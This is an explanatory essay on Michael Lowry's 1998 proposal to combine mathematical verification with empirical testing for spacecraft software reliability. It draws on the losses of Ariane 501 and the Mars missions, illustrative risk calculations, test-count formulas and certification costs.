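# Michael Lowry on combining mathematical verification with empirical testing for software reliability

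## Why is neither proof nor testing enough on its own?

Software reliability is the study of how often programs fail in use and how to know this before relying on them. Engineers mainly find out by running a program and looking at the results, or by reasoning about it mathematically. Michael Lowry was a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, in the Automated Software Engineering group, which built tools for generating programs from specifications and for searching programs for errors. In 1998, he, Mark Boyd and Deepak Kulkarni argued for a theory that would measure both kinds of evidence on one scale.

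Lowry's 2002 paper *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* contrasted the Mars rovers of the time with more autonomous ones to come. Controllers on Earth sent the existing rovers a few commands each Martian day, such as to roll ten metres north-east, and the rovers executed them blindly. A later rover might get a single command to drive a kilometre to a rock formation beyond the horizon. Software for that has orders of magnitude more possible execution paths, and flight managers were understandably reluctant to risk a mission on it.

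### One small program

Verification and validation (V&V) means checking that software meets its specification and that the specification meets the real need. For example, a hypothetical lander has two altimeters that each report height in whole metres. The specification for its program is "return the mean of the two readings", and the program adds the readings and halves the sum. The computer stores whole numbers in 16 bits, so the largest it can hold is 32,767.

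A tester enters 100 and 200 and gets 150. This is black-box testing, which means running a program on chosen inputs and judging only its outputs. The test shows that the real program, on the real computer, gives the right answer for that pair. The tester can only expect it to be right for the other pairs, of which there are about a billion, and here that expectation is wrong. If the inputs are 20,000 and 20,000, the sum does not fit into 16 bits. On many computers it wraps round to −25,536, and the program gives the lander an altitude of −12,768 metres. The mistake in the code is called a fault, and the wrong altitude it produces is called a failure.

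White-box testing chooses tests by looking at the code, for example by picking inputs so that every branch runs. It doesn't help with this program, which has no branches, so the first test already ran every line. The US aviation regulator requires complete coverage, by a strict structural measure, for critical flight software. In a case Lowry described, the manufacturer Honeywell doubted that even this would show that its operating system DEOS kept each program to its allotted time. Testing had missed a subtle error in the way DEOS managed time, which Lowry's group found without any advance hint of what was wrong.

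Formal verification means proving, by logic or exhaustive computation, that a program or a model of it has a stated property. For the averaging program, the proof is trivial because half the sum of two numbers is their mean. The proof covers every pair of inputs, whereas no test campaign could cover every input to a larger program. But it assumes whole numbers with no upper limit, which the lander's computer doesn't have, so the theorem is true only of a model that doesn't match the computer. If the engineers build the 16-bit limit into the model, the proof fails and exposes the fault. Suppose they repair the program and prove it again. If someone then fits an altimeter that reports in feet, the program still returns the mean of its two inputs, as specified, but the result is useless.

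Rushby, a verification specialist at the research institute SRI International, ranked wrong requirements first among the sources of error in flight software in his talk *Software Verification and System Assurance*. In his experience, the most common problem within formal verification itself is that people translate the requirements into logic incorrectly. He also said that testing remains necessary partly because even the most detailed model differs from the running code with its libraries and operating system. He was less worried about bugs in the proof tools because, although all such tools have had them, nobody had exploited one to prove a false theorem.

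A program can also be too large to verify completely. Model checking automates verification by exploring every reachable state of a program or model. A machine that checks a million cases a second would take about 18 minutes to check every pair of altimeter readings, but more than 36,000 years to check every combination of four. Practitioners therefore use compact representations of the states, simplify the model or check only part of the program. In *Establishing Flight Software Reliability*, Groce, Havelund and colleagues reported on their efforts to verify file systems at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. In three months of work on a proof of the design, they proved over 230 theorems and the partial correctness of one function, the one that creates a directory. Even the simpler storage modules had too many states to explore. The team turned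 to automated testing, in some cases using a model checker to choose the operations, and found hundreds of errors.

Checking only part of a program risks missing errors in the rest, as Lowry's group learned with Remote Agent, experimental control software that flew on the probe Deep Space 1. The group modelled portions of the code by hand and found five unknown bugs before the software went into operation in May 1999. Soon after the experiment began in space, the software deadlocked in a portion that nobody had model-checked. The Remote Agent team then gave Lowry's group the subsystem's 10,000 lines of code and a weekend to find the error. The group found it by combining inspection with model checking. It was nearly identical to an error they had caught earlier in a different subsystem.

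### Why duplicates fail together, and why probability still applies

Engineers protect against hardware failure by duplicating the hardware. If each of two computers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns are independent, both break down in one flight in a million. Duplicating the averaging program does not give this protection, because both copies contain the same design error and return −12,768 at 20,000 metres. A backup written by a different team gives more protection, but Rushby warned against multiplying the two failure probabilities even then. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably a difficult case, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too, and measuring that dependence is infeasible.

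A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, but Rushby explains that it still has a probability of failure because the circumstances in which it runs vary at random. The operational profile gives the probabilities with which different inputs occur in real use. Suppose a lander makes one in a thousand of its altitude calculations above 16.4 kilometres, where the sum overflows. The probability of failure on demand, the chance that the program fails when called on once, is then 0.001. If the same program runs in a craft that makes half its calculations above that height, the probability is 0.5.

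A program's probability of failure depends on how the program is used. Random tests can support a claim about that probability if the testers draw inputs from a profile that matches this use. Confidence here means the degree of that support, expressed as a number. Rushby put the practical limit of such measurement at around one failure in 10,000 demands. For airliner flight control, he cited a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours.

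### Four missions

Lowry used four missions to illustrate the problem, three of which ended in total loss. The official inquiries into those losses correct him on several details, and substantially on Mars Climate Orbiter.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Software in the unit that measured the rocket's orientation converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit to a 16-bit number. The value was too large for 16 bits, so the unit shut down. Its backup, which had identical hardware and software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position. The code came from Ariane 4, which gains horizontal velocity at a fifth of the rate, and the calculation served no purpose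 after lift-off.

Lowry wrote that overflow protection had been removed, but according to the inquiry board's report, ESA's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had never added it to the variable that overflowed. They had identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's load, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was an informal proof, and its premise was false for the new trajectory. A formal proof from the same premise would also have succeeded. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran one, largely because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

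In July 1997, Mars Pathfinder lost some of its science data to unexplained system resets. Lowry attributes the resets to a priority inversion, in which a high-priority process ends up waiting for lower-priority ones. The high-priority process that managed the data bus was waiting for a low-priority weather process to finish. If an interrupt woke the communications process during that wait, the delay exceeded the limit set by a watchdog timer, which then reset the system. A standard remedy, priority inheritance, temporarily raises the low-priority process to the priority of the process waiting for it, but an engineer had left it out to save processor time.

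Lowry reported the later judgement that black-box testing could not have detected this fault. That may be too strong, since the resets occurred in operation and a long enough test might have triggered one. But a tester who controls only the inputs cannot choose the order in which processes interrupt each other. Model checking explores those orders systematically, so it is the obvious method to try here, provided the model includes all three processes and the timer.

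NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 after a confusion of units. Lowry wrote that an onboard calculation measured engine thrust in foot-pounds and that a ground program took the figures for newton-metres, but both are units of torque or energy, not thrust. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) identifies the quantity as impulse, which is force multiplied by time. A ground program delivered it in pound-force seconds, while the navigation software expected newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. The orbiter also performed the calculation on board, correctly and in metric units.

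The firings were small, but they came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the error accumulated over nine months. Later estimates put the closest approach to Mars at 57 kilometres, when the craft needed at least 80 to survive. Lowry's slip is a little surprising, because Peter Norvig, who headed his division at Ames, sat on the investigation board, and Lowry thanks him in the paper. The slip also matters for the argument, because a tool that examined only the flight software would have found nothing wrong with this calculation.

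The written interface specification required metric units, so an attempt to prove that the ground program met it should have failed. A test would also have revealed the error if someone had compared the output file with an independently calculated value. The board wrote that end-to-end testing of this software did not appear to have taken place. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) likewise blamed a V&V process that did not confirm that the navigation software met its requirements. The navigators could also have checked against the velocity figures that the orbiter already routinely sent to Earth, but they did not know about these until long after launch.

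Contact with Mars Polar Lander ended on 3 December 1999. It sent no data during its descent, so the cause had to be inferred. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space* (2000) presents compelling evidence that the engines shut down too early, but lists six other explanations as plausible. Sensors in the legs were meant to signal contact with the ground. When the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, the jolt could trigger a sensor for a few hundredths of a second, long enough for the software to record a touchdown. The software began to act on that record at 40 metres, and would then have cut the engines immediately. One extra line of code to reset the record would have prevented this.

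Lowry gave the height as 30 metres and wrote that the designers did not realise the legs would set off the sensors. The flight software chapter of JPL's report gives a more complicated account. Leg tests had shown the false signals, and a system requirement barred the use of sensor data above a set height. But that requirement was left out of the software requirements, neither set of requirements described the false signals, and the programmers did not know about them. A proof that the software met its requirements might therefore have succeeded despite the fault. A model checker would have found the fault if its model of the sensors allowed a false signal at leg deployment, but somebody would have had to think of including that possibility.

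Testing came closer to catching the fault. Graham Warwick, who covered the inquiry for Flightglobal, reported that engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the signals did not show up, and did not repeat the tests with the correct wiring. Review also failed to catch it. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them.

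### Lowry's four lessons

Lowry first concluded from these cases that software failures are latent design errors, and that duplicate equipment is unlikely to protect against them. Ariane 501 fits this conclusion almost perfectly.

Lowry's second lesson is that aerospace software is too complex for anything like complete test coverage, and that interactions between processes and subsystems are the hardest to cover. Pathfinder is good evidence for this. The three losses are weaker evidence, because in each case the investigators could name a feasible test that the project had skipped or carried out badly. Since nobody can test everything, someone has to choose what to test, and the losses suggest that this choice can rest on the same mistaken assumption as the code.

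Third, he warned that removing run-time protection to gain speed has often led to failures, even when engineers do it very carefully. In both of his examples, the engineers had left a protection out to gain speed rather than removed an existing one.

The last lesson is that software qualified in one setting is not necessarily safe when reused in a slightly different one. Engineers can predict that a mechanical part will work within the range of conditions it has already survived. Software behaves less regularly, and Lowry called the idea of a safe operating envelope for it "fundamentally mistaken". The Ariane 501 failure does not support so broad a claim. The conversion that failed had a safe range, up to 32,767, and one of the ESA board's complaints was that the unit's specification did not state such limits.

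## What did Lowry, Boyd and Kulkarni propose in 1998?

In *Towards a Theory for Integration of Mathematical Verification and Empirical Testing*, Lowry, Boyd and Kulkarni (1998) set out to combine proof and testing in one theory. The two methods miss different faults, so a project with a limited budget has to decide how much of each to do. The paper appeared at an IEEE conference on automated software engineering in Honolulu that October. Its full text is hard to obtain and catalogues list it without an abstract, so little beyond its subject is on record. Later authors have credited it with a claim about the cost of confidence in software.

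The aim goes back at least to *A Strategy for Effective Integration of Verification and Testing Techniques*, a 1980 University of Colorado report for the US Army Research Office. A strategy can be as simple as an order in which to use the methods, whereas a theory should predict how much reliability a given mix of them will produce. The steps below illustrate how such a prediction could work, but they are a reconstruction with made-up numbers, not Lowry's own calculation.

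### From faults to a budget

The V&V manager first sorts the faults the program may contain into classes, such as mistakes in handling ordinary inputs or in the timing of concurrent processes. The manager then estimates how much harm a fault in each class would do if it stayed in the program. The manager also needs each method's weekly cost and its detection rate for each class, which is the chance that a week's work finds such a fault. The manager can then calculate how much risk another week of each method would remove, choose the best one, and stop when another week would cost more than it saves.

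The harm that faults cause matters more here than their number. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared debug testing, in which testers look for faults, with operational testing, in which they draw inputs from the operational profile. In their model, the technique that was best at finding failures could still leave the program less reliable than another would, because the failures it found hardly ever occurred in use. They therefore judged a method by delivered reliability, which is the program's reliability after testers have fixed everything they found. Neither kind of testing was better in every case. Their measure treats all failures as equally serious, but the manager of a space mission would want to weight them by the damage they could do.

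### A lander with two faults

Suppose a lander's program contains one input fault and one timing fault. If nobody finds them, the input fault has a 20% chance of destroying the mission and the timing fault has a 10% chance. Together that is roughly 30 percentage points of risk. (The exact figure is 28, since both faults might strike on the same mission.)

The team has ten weeks, and every week costs the same. A week of testing has a 50% chance of finding the input fault, if it is still there, and a 5% chance of finding the timing fault. A week of model checking has a 10% chance of finding the input fault and a 40% chance of finding the timing fault, but the team first needs two weeks to build a model. The engineers correctly repair every fault they find.

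If all these chances are independent, the risk that remains after t weeks of testing and m weeks of model checking, in percentage points, is

20 × 0.5ᵗ × 0.9ᵐ + 10 × 0.95ᵗ × 0.6ᵐ

where the part before the plus sign comes from the input fault and the rest from the timing fault.

| Plan for the ten weeks | Input fault | Timing fault | Total risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 testing | 0.02 | 5.99 | 6.01 |
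| 2 set-up, 8 model checking | 8.61 | 0.17 | 8.78 |
| 4 testing, 2 set-up, 4 model checking | 0.82 | 1.06 | 1.88 |

No other split into whole weeks does better than four weeks of testing and four of model checking, because each method soon starts to remove less risk per week. The first week of testing removes 10.5 points of risk, but the fifth would remove only about 1. By then most of the remaining risk comes from the timing fault, which testing rarely finds. Six more weeks of testing would remove 3.4 points, whereas two weeks of set-up and four of model checking remove 7.5.

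A manager who looked only one week ahead would never start on the model, because the first week of set-up removes no risk. That would be the right choice on a project of five weeks or less, where testing alone beats every plan that includes the model checker. Menzies and Cukic (2000) similarly argued in *When to Test Less* that a few randomly selected tests are adequate for many small projects.

The manager can use the same formula to decide when to stop. An eleventh week, spent on model checking, would reduce the risk by another half a percentage point. If the mission is worth $200 million, that reduction is worth $1 million, so the team should continue if the week costs less than that.

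### Faults that both methods miss

The formula multiplies the chance that testing misses a fault by the chance that the model checker misses it. This relies on the assumption that a fault the testers missed is no harder than usual for the model checker to find. Rushby warned against making the same assumption about backup programs written by different teams.

If the misses instead overlap as much as the stated rates allow, the method that is worse at finding a given fault never catches it when the better method has missed it. The four-and-four plan then leaves 2.55 points instead of 1.88, which is still less than half of what testing alone leaves. The increase is limited because the two methods have such different strengths.

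A shared blind spot is much worse. Suppose there is an even chance that the timing fault depends on something missing from both the test bench and the model, and that otherwise the rates above hold. The false touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander could have been such a thing, since the software requirements did not mention it. Then 5 points of risk remain however long the team works. The four-and-four plan leaves 6.3 points, but a manager who assumed independence would still believe it left 1.9. Moving a week from model checking to testing gives the best split but lowers the risk only slightly. The team would do better to look for what both methods leave out, for example by testing with the real sensors.

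### Using a proof to make each test count for more

In the lander example, testing and model checking are independent of each other. Cukic (1997), in *Combining testing and correctness verification in software reliability assessment*, had already proposed a closer connection, in which engineers prove a limited property of the program that lets them infer its behavior on many inputs from its behavior on one.

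The averaging program for the two altimeters shows how this could work. Its answer and the correct answer both depend only on the sum of the two readings, which is easy to prove from the code even with the 16-bit limit. A test with 100 and 200 therefore also covers 50 and 250, and every other pair that adds up to 300. The billion or so pairs have only 65,535 possible sums, and a computer can test one pair for each sum in minutes. Nearly half of the tests would fail, so the engineers would discover the overflow without having thought of it beforehand.

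Cukic described the effect as removing one or more dimensions from the space of inputs. The paper applied the method to two aerospace programs, a simplified controller for a satellite's pitch and an automatic landing program for aircraft. Cukic reported that engineers could also determine exactly how small a fault might be, and that the reliability estimate became less sensitive to the operational profile. In the averaging program, the profile matters less because engineers who have tested every sum no longer need to know which sums are common.

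This complicates the budget, because a week of proof now raises the value of every later week of testing, and the lander formula has no term for that. The engineers also take on a new risk, because an error in the proof may lead them to draw thousands of false conclusions from one passed test. Success with two control programs is encouraging but limited evidence, since a large program may not have such a convenient structure.

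### What "towards" concedes

To use a formula like the lander's on a real project, a manager would need detection rates for each method and class of fault, the overlap between methods, the cost of each method, and the harm each fault could do. No established figures for these existed in 1998. Frankl and colleagues wrote that year that attempts to link test coverage with software quality were "at best preliminary", and that case studies of formal methods varied greatly in care and results. In 2002, Lowry still found quantitative data on software reliability scarce, although data on cost and schedule were plentiful.

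Lowry later took part in an attempt to measure how the methods compare. Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, gave teams of two people 16 hours on each of three successive versions of the control program for K9, an experimental Mars rover. The code contained ten usable planted faults, all of them mistakes that the developers had once made and corrected. One team tested the program and another used a model checker. A third used runtime analysis, which can examine a single run for signs that a different ordering of events would cause an error. (A fourth team worked on different code, so its results are not comparable.)

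For timing faults, the results resemble the made-up rates. All three teams found the simplest deadlock, but only the model-checking team found the most complex one. The testers never found the one data race, a fault in which processes use the same variable at the same time without protection. The ordinary faults fit less well, because the model-checking team also found more of those than the testers did. The testers missed two faults that malformed plans would have triggered, even though they had set out to try such plans. If this held generally, the best mix would contain much less testing than the lander's. Two people per team is too few to establish that, and Brat and colleagues said they were not claiming any statistically valid conclusion.

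The results for faults that nobody had planted suggest the opposite. The teams reported 18 of them, and the model-checking team found only two, both of which another team also found. Testing and runtime analysis found many more, with little overlap between them. But Brat and colleagues could not tell whether some of the reports described the same fault, and they left all 18 out of their comparison. That omission is unfortunate because projects use these techniques to find unknown faults.

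Frankl and colleagues had explained why faults are hard to count. Engineers identify a fault by the change that removes it, and many different changes would usually work, so two teams debugging the same program could list different faults. Frankl and colleagues instead used failure regions, which are sets of inputs on which the program fails until a particular change makes it handle them correctly. A theory based on classes of fault needs a definition of this kind before anyone can measure its detection rates.

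The assumption that engineers repair every error they find is also optimistic. Brat and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two teams built a badge reader from the same requirements, which contained two errors planted by the organisers. The team using formal methods found both errors but did not correct them. Its program passed 77 of 100 tests, while the conventional team's program had a reliability of 0.56. With the two errors corrected, the formal methods team's program would have reached a reliability of 0.98.

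The effort required is also hard to estimate. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, divided the work of model checking into writing the models, running the tool, and rewriting the models until the tool can finish and give acceptable results. The lander example simplifies all the writing and rewriting to two weeks at the start. On the rover, the model-checking team spent more time on set-up for the first version than for either of the later ones, so the method takes less time per version if a team can reuse its models.

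The 1998 paper had little visible influence on these efforts to measure. Brat and colleagues did not cite it, although Lowry was one of them. Bradbury, Cordy and Dingel did not cite it either in *An Empirical Framework for Comparing Effectiveness of Testing and Property-Based Formal Analysis* (2005). They still listed as an open question whether combining the two approaches could ever find more bugs, or find them more efficiently, than either alone. To answer it, they proposed running both methods on the same mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate errors, and comparing which errors each method detects, how much the two overlap and how long they take. Their preliminary results led them to expect that each method would find some bugs the other could not.

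Others have worked on parts of the same problem. *How verified (or tested) is my code?* applied mutants to both proof and testing, and treated each surviving mutant as a weakness for the engineer to examine. *The Relevance of Assumptions and Context Factors for the Integration of Inspections* (2013) said that the benefit of combining testing with manual inspection of software depends on knowing how defects are distributed between the two.

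Mutants could provide data on detection rates and overlap, but not on how much harm a fault would cause. A mutant that fails on one input in a billion adds as much to a simple count as one that fails on every landing. To calculate risk from such counts, a manager would still need the operational profile and an estimate of the harm from each failure.

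## What does confidence in software cost?

Later authors mostly cite the 1998 paper for a claim about cost. Fu, Nair and Menzies (2016), in *Why is Differential Evolution Better than Grid Search for Tuning Defect Predictors?*, credit Lowry, Boyd and Kulkarni with the view that budgets for assessing software are finite while "assessment effectiveness increases exponentially with assessment effort". Tu and Nair (2018), in *Is One Hyperparameter Optimizer Enough?*, repeat this almost word for word. Both reference lists identify the 1998 paper as the source, but they misspell Kulkarni's name in the same way and Nair co-wrote both papers, so the second is hardly independent evidence of what Lowry wrote. Neither paper quotes the 1998 text, and Lowry's 2002 paper does not repeat the claim or cite the earlier work.

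Fu, Nair and Menzies warn that exponential effort quickly exhausts finite resources, which follows only if effort grows exponentially with effectiveness. Taken literally, their claim is the reverse, that effectiveness grows exponentially with effort, so each week of work would achieve more than the week before. *Tuning for Software Analytics* (Fu, Menzies and Shen, 2016) gives both versions in consecutive sentences and cites nobody for either. *How to "DODGE" Complex Software Analytics* (Agrawal, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives only the version in which effort grows exponentially, and cites the tuning paper for it rather than Lowry.

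These papers all come from one circle of researchers around North Carolina State University. They use the claim to argue that if nobody can afford to assess a whole program thoroughly, it makes sense to spend most of the money on the parts that a statistical model predicts are likely to be faulty.

### How many tests it takes

Fu, Menzies and Shen backed the claim with a formula for black-box testing. Suppose that each test, drawn at random from the operational profile, has a probability x of making the program fail. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − x, and N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − x)ᴺ. The chance C of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − x)ᴺ, which rearranges to

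N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − x)

On the lander where the altimeter program fails once in a thousand calculations, x is 0.001, and a tester needs 2,301 random tests for a 90% chance of seeing the overflow. The table lists the number of tests for this and two other failure probabilities.

| Failure probability per test | 90% chance of seeing a failure | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 229 | 458 | 687 |
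| 1 in 1,000 | 2,301 | 4,603 | 6,904 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 46,049 | 69,074 |

Along each row, each step to the next column adds the same number of tests, about 2,301 for the altimeter program, and cuts the chance of missing the fault to a tenth. Doubt therefore shrinks exponentially as tests accumulate. If "effectiveness" means this reduction in doubt, the sentence credited to Lowry is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion that costs explode.

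The reverse version, that a linear increase in C can take exponentially more effort, is looser. Raising C from 50% to 51% takes 20 more tests at x = 0.001, whereas raising it from 98% to 99% takes 693. Each percentage point costs more than the one before, and no number of tests reaches 100%. But this steepness comes from counting in percentage points, and it only becomes severe near certainty. The example that Fu, Menzies and Shen chose, going from 90% to 98%, takes 1.7 times as many tests. (They print 3,901 for the larger number, but their formula gives 3,910.)

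Down each column, every extra zero in the failure rate multiplies the number of tests by ten, so the effort is exponential only in the number of zeros. If one simulated landing takes ten minutes, a computer needs 32 days to run 4,603 of them. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes most of a year, and showing the one-in-a-billion rates expected in aviation would take tens of thousands of years.

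The formula has no term for program size, so a thousand-line program and a million-line program need the same number of tests to support the same claim, although each test of the larger one may take longer. Exhaustive checking covers rare inputs as well as common ones, so meeting a stricter failure rate takes no extra work, but the number of states grows exponentially with the memory the program uses. This gives a project some reason to test for modest reliability and reserve proof for small components that must hardly ever fail.

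### Are so many tests necessary?

Tim Menzies, who co-wrote both 2016 papers, had earlier argued that such numbers are far too high. In *Testing Systems That Change*, Menzies, Cukic and Singh (2000) plotted the same relation, marked the 4,603 tests on it, and called the result a massive over-estimate because it ignores the program's internal structure. They proposed instead a rule of thumb they named "Tim's law", which holds that a few random probes will often yield as much information as many carefully considered ones.

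Some of their evidence came from outside the field of software testing. In a 1994 experiment on six scheduling problems, a random, partial search succeeded on every attempt and took 10 to 68 seconds. A full search took 66 to 255 seconds and failed on as many as 30% of its attempts at one problem. They also cited findings that most small changes to a program do not change its results, which suggests that many different tests would reveal the same things.

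Menzies and Cukic then simulated programs as networks of connected conditions and calculated how many random tests would give a 99% chance of reaching a given point. In 36% of 100,000 runs, a hundred tests or fewer were enough, but 20% would have needed more than a million. This makes the rule risky for anyone who doesn't know which kind of program they have. They proposed using the program's shape to decide whether quick testing would do as well as an elaborate campaign.

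If a fault causes one failure in a thousand random tests, a 99% chance of seeing it does take 4,603 tests, whatever the program looks like inside, so the formula isn't really an overestimate. The simulations instead cast doubt on whether the interesting parts of a program are usually that hard to reach. But reaching a part is easier than making it fail. The first test of the altimeter program ran every line and still missed the overflow.

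Menzies and colleagues accepted a similar limit. They wrote that their average-case analysis applied to testing in the sense of reaching parts of a program, not to locating or removing faults in mission-critical systems. That exception covers nearly all the software Lowry was worried about. The objection still seems sound for a small project that can tolerate an occasional failure.

### Lowry's model of errors and size

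In 2002 Lowry wanted to know how many critical errors to expect as spacecraft software continued to grow, but he had few figures on reliability to work from. Voyager flew in 1977 with 3,000 lines of code, and Mars Pathfinder flew twenty years later with 160,000, so the code doubled about every three and a half years. The International Space Station had 1.7 million lines by 2000.

He therefore borrowed from research on cost. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, had fitted statistical models to many projects and found that cost and schedule grow faster than the size of the program. A main reason is the work of tracking down unintended interactions between distant components. If every component interacted with every other, the number of interactions would grow as the square of the number of components. In practice interactions are sparser, and the cost data fit an exponent of 1.2, or 1.1 in organisations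 with mature development processes. Lowry assumed that errors grow in the same way, since the same interactions cause them:

expected critical errors = k × (S / M)^1.2

Here S is the number of lines of code and M is the number of lines per module, which he took to be 100. He set the constant k so that a program of 100,000 lines has 0.4 critical errors on average. The model then gives 0.025 errors at 10,000 lines and 6.3 at a million, so a program ten times as large has about 16 times as many errors. Errors grow much more slowly than exponentially with program size, but errors per mission would still rise exponentially over the years because the size of the software was growing exponentially.

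Lowry described the risk both as an average of 0.4 errors and as a 40% chance of an error, which are slightly different. If errors occur independently, an average of 0.4 means a 67% chance of having none. The chance of having none falls to 40% at 200,000 lines and about one in 500 at a million. Lowry concluded that missions with much more than 200,000 lines were unlikely to be free of critical errors unless tools and methods improved.

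The figure of 0.4 is the least certain part of the model. Lowry considered it cautious and pointed to Pathfinder and the two Mars craft lost in 1999, but he did not say how many missions he had counted or how many of them had no critical error. The error that caused the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter was in a program on the ground, so it is poor evidence about errors in flight software. The exponent is reasonable but also a guess, because a program can become more expensive without becoming less reliable. The model predicts about 2 critical errors for the Space Shuttle's 430,000 lines and 12 for the Space Station, the two largest systems in Lowry's list, but he did not compare these predictions with the systems' records.

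Lowry wrote that the model "has not been validated" and offered it as a way to think about past trends and about what different tools could do. It is more useful for thinking about tools, because a tool's relative effect does not depend on whether the starting figure should be 0.4 or 0.1.

### What moves the line

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the model is a straight line that rises with program size. Lowry described four ways to make software more reliable. A better development process makes the line less steep. Code generators, which turn a short specification into a longer program, move the line to the right because people make mistakes in proportion to what they write, not what the generator produces. Analysis tools such as model checkers move the line down by finding errors that testing misses. Programs can also detect errors while running and recover from them, for example by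 catching an arithmetic overflow instead of shutting down.

The table applies the model to three of these. It assumes that k stays the same when the process improves, that the generator writes five lines for each line of specification, and that engineers correctly repair the 90% of errors that the analysis tools find. The 90% is only an example. The five-to-one ratio comes from Lowry's comparison, in which the team that wrote Cassini's 32,000 lines by hand could in theory have generated Pathfinder's 160,000 in the same time.

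| Change | Critical errors at 100,000 lines | At 1 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| Mature process (exponent 1.1) | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Code generator | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Analysis tools | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| All three | 0.02 or less | 0.04 |

With all three approaches, a program of a million lines would have about as many critical errors as one of 16,000 lines written in the ordinary way. Analysis tools alone would have to find 94% of the errors to bring a million lines down to 0.4 errors. Lowry thought all the approaches would have to work together, and the arithmetic supports this, at least if their effects multiply as assumed here.

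Lowry doubted that code generators would deliver the gains expected of them. For mission-critical software, he wrote, certification costs dominate development costs. A generator that writes code five times faster saves little if people must examine every generated line as closely as before. The commercial generators of the time produced no record of how they derived their code, so with few exceptions, checking the specification did not count towards certifying the program. Generators that produced efficient code also introduced new interactions between distant parts of it.

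His group responded by generating the evidence along with the code. Its system, Amphion/NAV, produced navigation programs that estimate a craft's position and speed from noisy sensors. A theorem prover derived each program from the specification, and the system turned the derivation into an English explanation that traced each statement back to its origin. The group was also working on annotations that would let a separate tool check, for instance, that a program used physical units consistently. Lowry reported early results but no figures for what this saved in certification, although that saving was the purpose of the work.

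### The falling price of analysis

According to Lowry, one person using model checking could analyse 30 lines of source code a day in 1997 and 1,000 by 2002. At these rates, a program of 100,000 lines would have taken one person more than 13 years in 1997 and 100 working days in 2002.

The gain came partly from removing manual work. At first Lowry's colleagues rewrote each program by hand in the language of an existing model checker. Then they built translators, and finally their own model checker, Java PathFinder, which runs compiled Java programs directly. Compressing the stored states cut the memory it needed by a factor of ten. Treating states as equal when they differ only in where an object is stored in memory often cut the number of states by another factor of ten. Other tools remove code that doesn't affect the property being checked or replace detailed data with simpler categories.

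Simplifying the data can also produce false alarms, which somebody has to investigate, and a person still has to build a model of the program's environment. Lines per day is therefore a rough measure that does not account for how many errors the analysis would miss or how hard the properties were to check. The figures are also for the group that built the tool, so other engineers would probably have been slower.

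According to Fu, Menzies and Shen, human reviewers get through 8 to 20 lines of code a minute, and a review team can have as many as six members, all of whom read the same code. Six people would need between about 60 and 160 person-days to review 100,000 lines, which is close to the figure that model checking at Ames had come down to by 2002. Fu, Menzies and Shen also cite detection rates for industrial reviews that range from 21% of defects for loosely structured inspections to around 60%. Model checking could find timing errors that readers easily overlook.

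### Where the money goes now

Lowry's remark about certification has held up well. *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, Brat's review of five years of NASA research, put V&V at 75% of the cost of developing software for a new commercial transport aircraft. By that figure, a tool that wrote all the code for free could save at most a quarter of the cost. Brat mostly blamed the certification standard then in use, which relied heavily on testing. *Testing Software Systems* (2022) gives a lower share for safety-critical systems in general, more than half of the budget, but that covers a system's whole life, not just its development.

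Finding faults late adds to the cost. According to Brat, engineers introduce 80 to 90% of faults between the requirements and the code, but the usual process catches 96% of faults in testing. By then a repair can mean redesigning the system or even changing its requirements. Brat therefore wanted to check designs before anyone wrote code from them. In a trial on a model of a transport aircraft, Brat's colleagues adapted 20 requirements for the guidance system from those of the Boeing 737 and verified 17. They verified ten directly by model checking, one by a more limited form of model checking plus testing, and six by breaking them into smaller claims. The remaining three requirements concerned behaviour that the model did not include.

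Somebody had to write those 20 requirements in a form that a computer could check, and a cheaper proof tool does not remove the cost of that work. Brat reported that industry did not use formal languages for requirements, because engineers found them either too mathematical or not expressive enough.

AI agents can now write proofs that a computer checks, which should lower the cost of proving things about programs, but someone still has to choose what to prove. If the requirements were as incomplete as Mars Polar Lander's, the agents would produce proofs of the wrong properties more quickly.

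## Can proofs and test results together satisfy a certifier?

Certification means that a regulator accepts, on submitted evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In commercial aviation, a given kind of catastrophic failure must not be expected to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby shows how engineers turn this requirement into a failure rate. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten subsystems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, each of those 100 failures can occur at most about once in a billion hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

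No feasible test can show that software meets this requirement. A billion hours is 114,000 years, and even 1,000 copies of the program running at once would need more than a century. Butler and Johnson (1993), in *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software*, concluded that engineers should give up measuring such reliability and concentrate on getting the design right, with proof as a main tool. But the certifier then has evidence that isn't expressed as a failure rate, which is what the requirement specifies.

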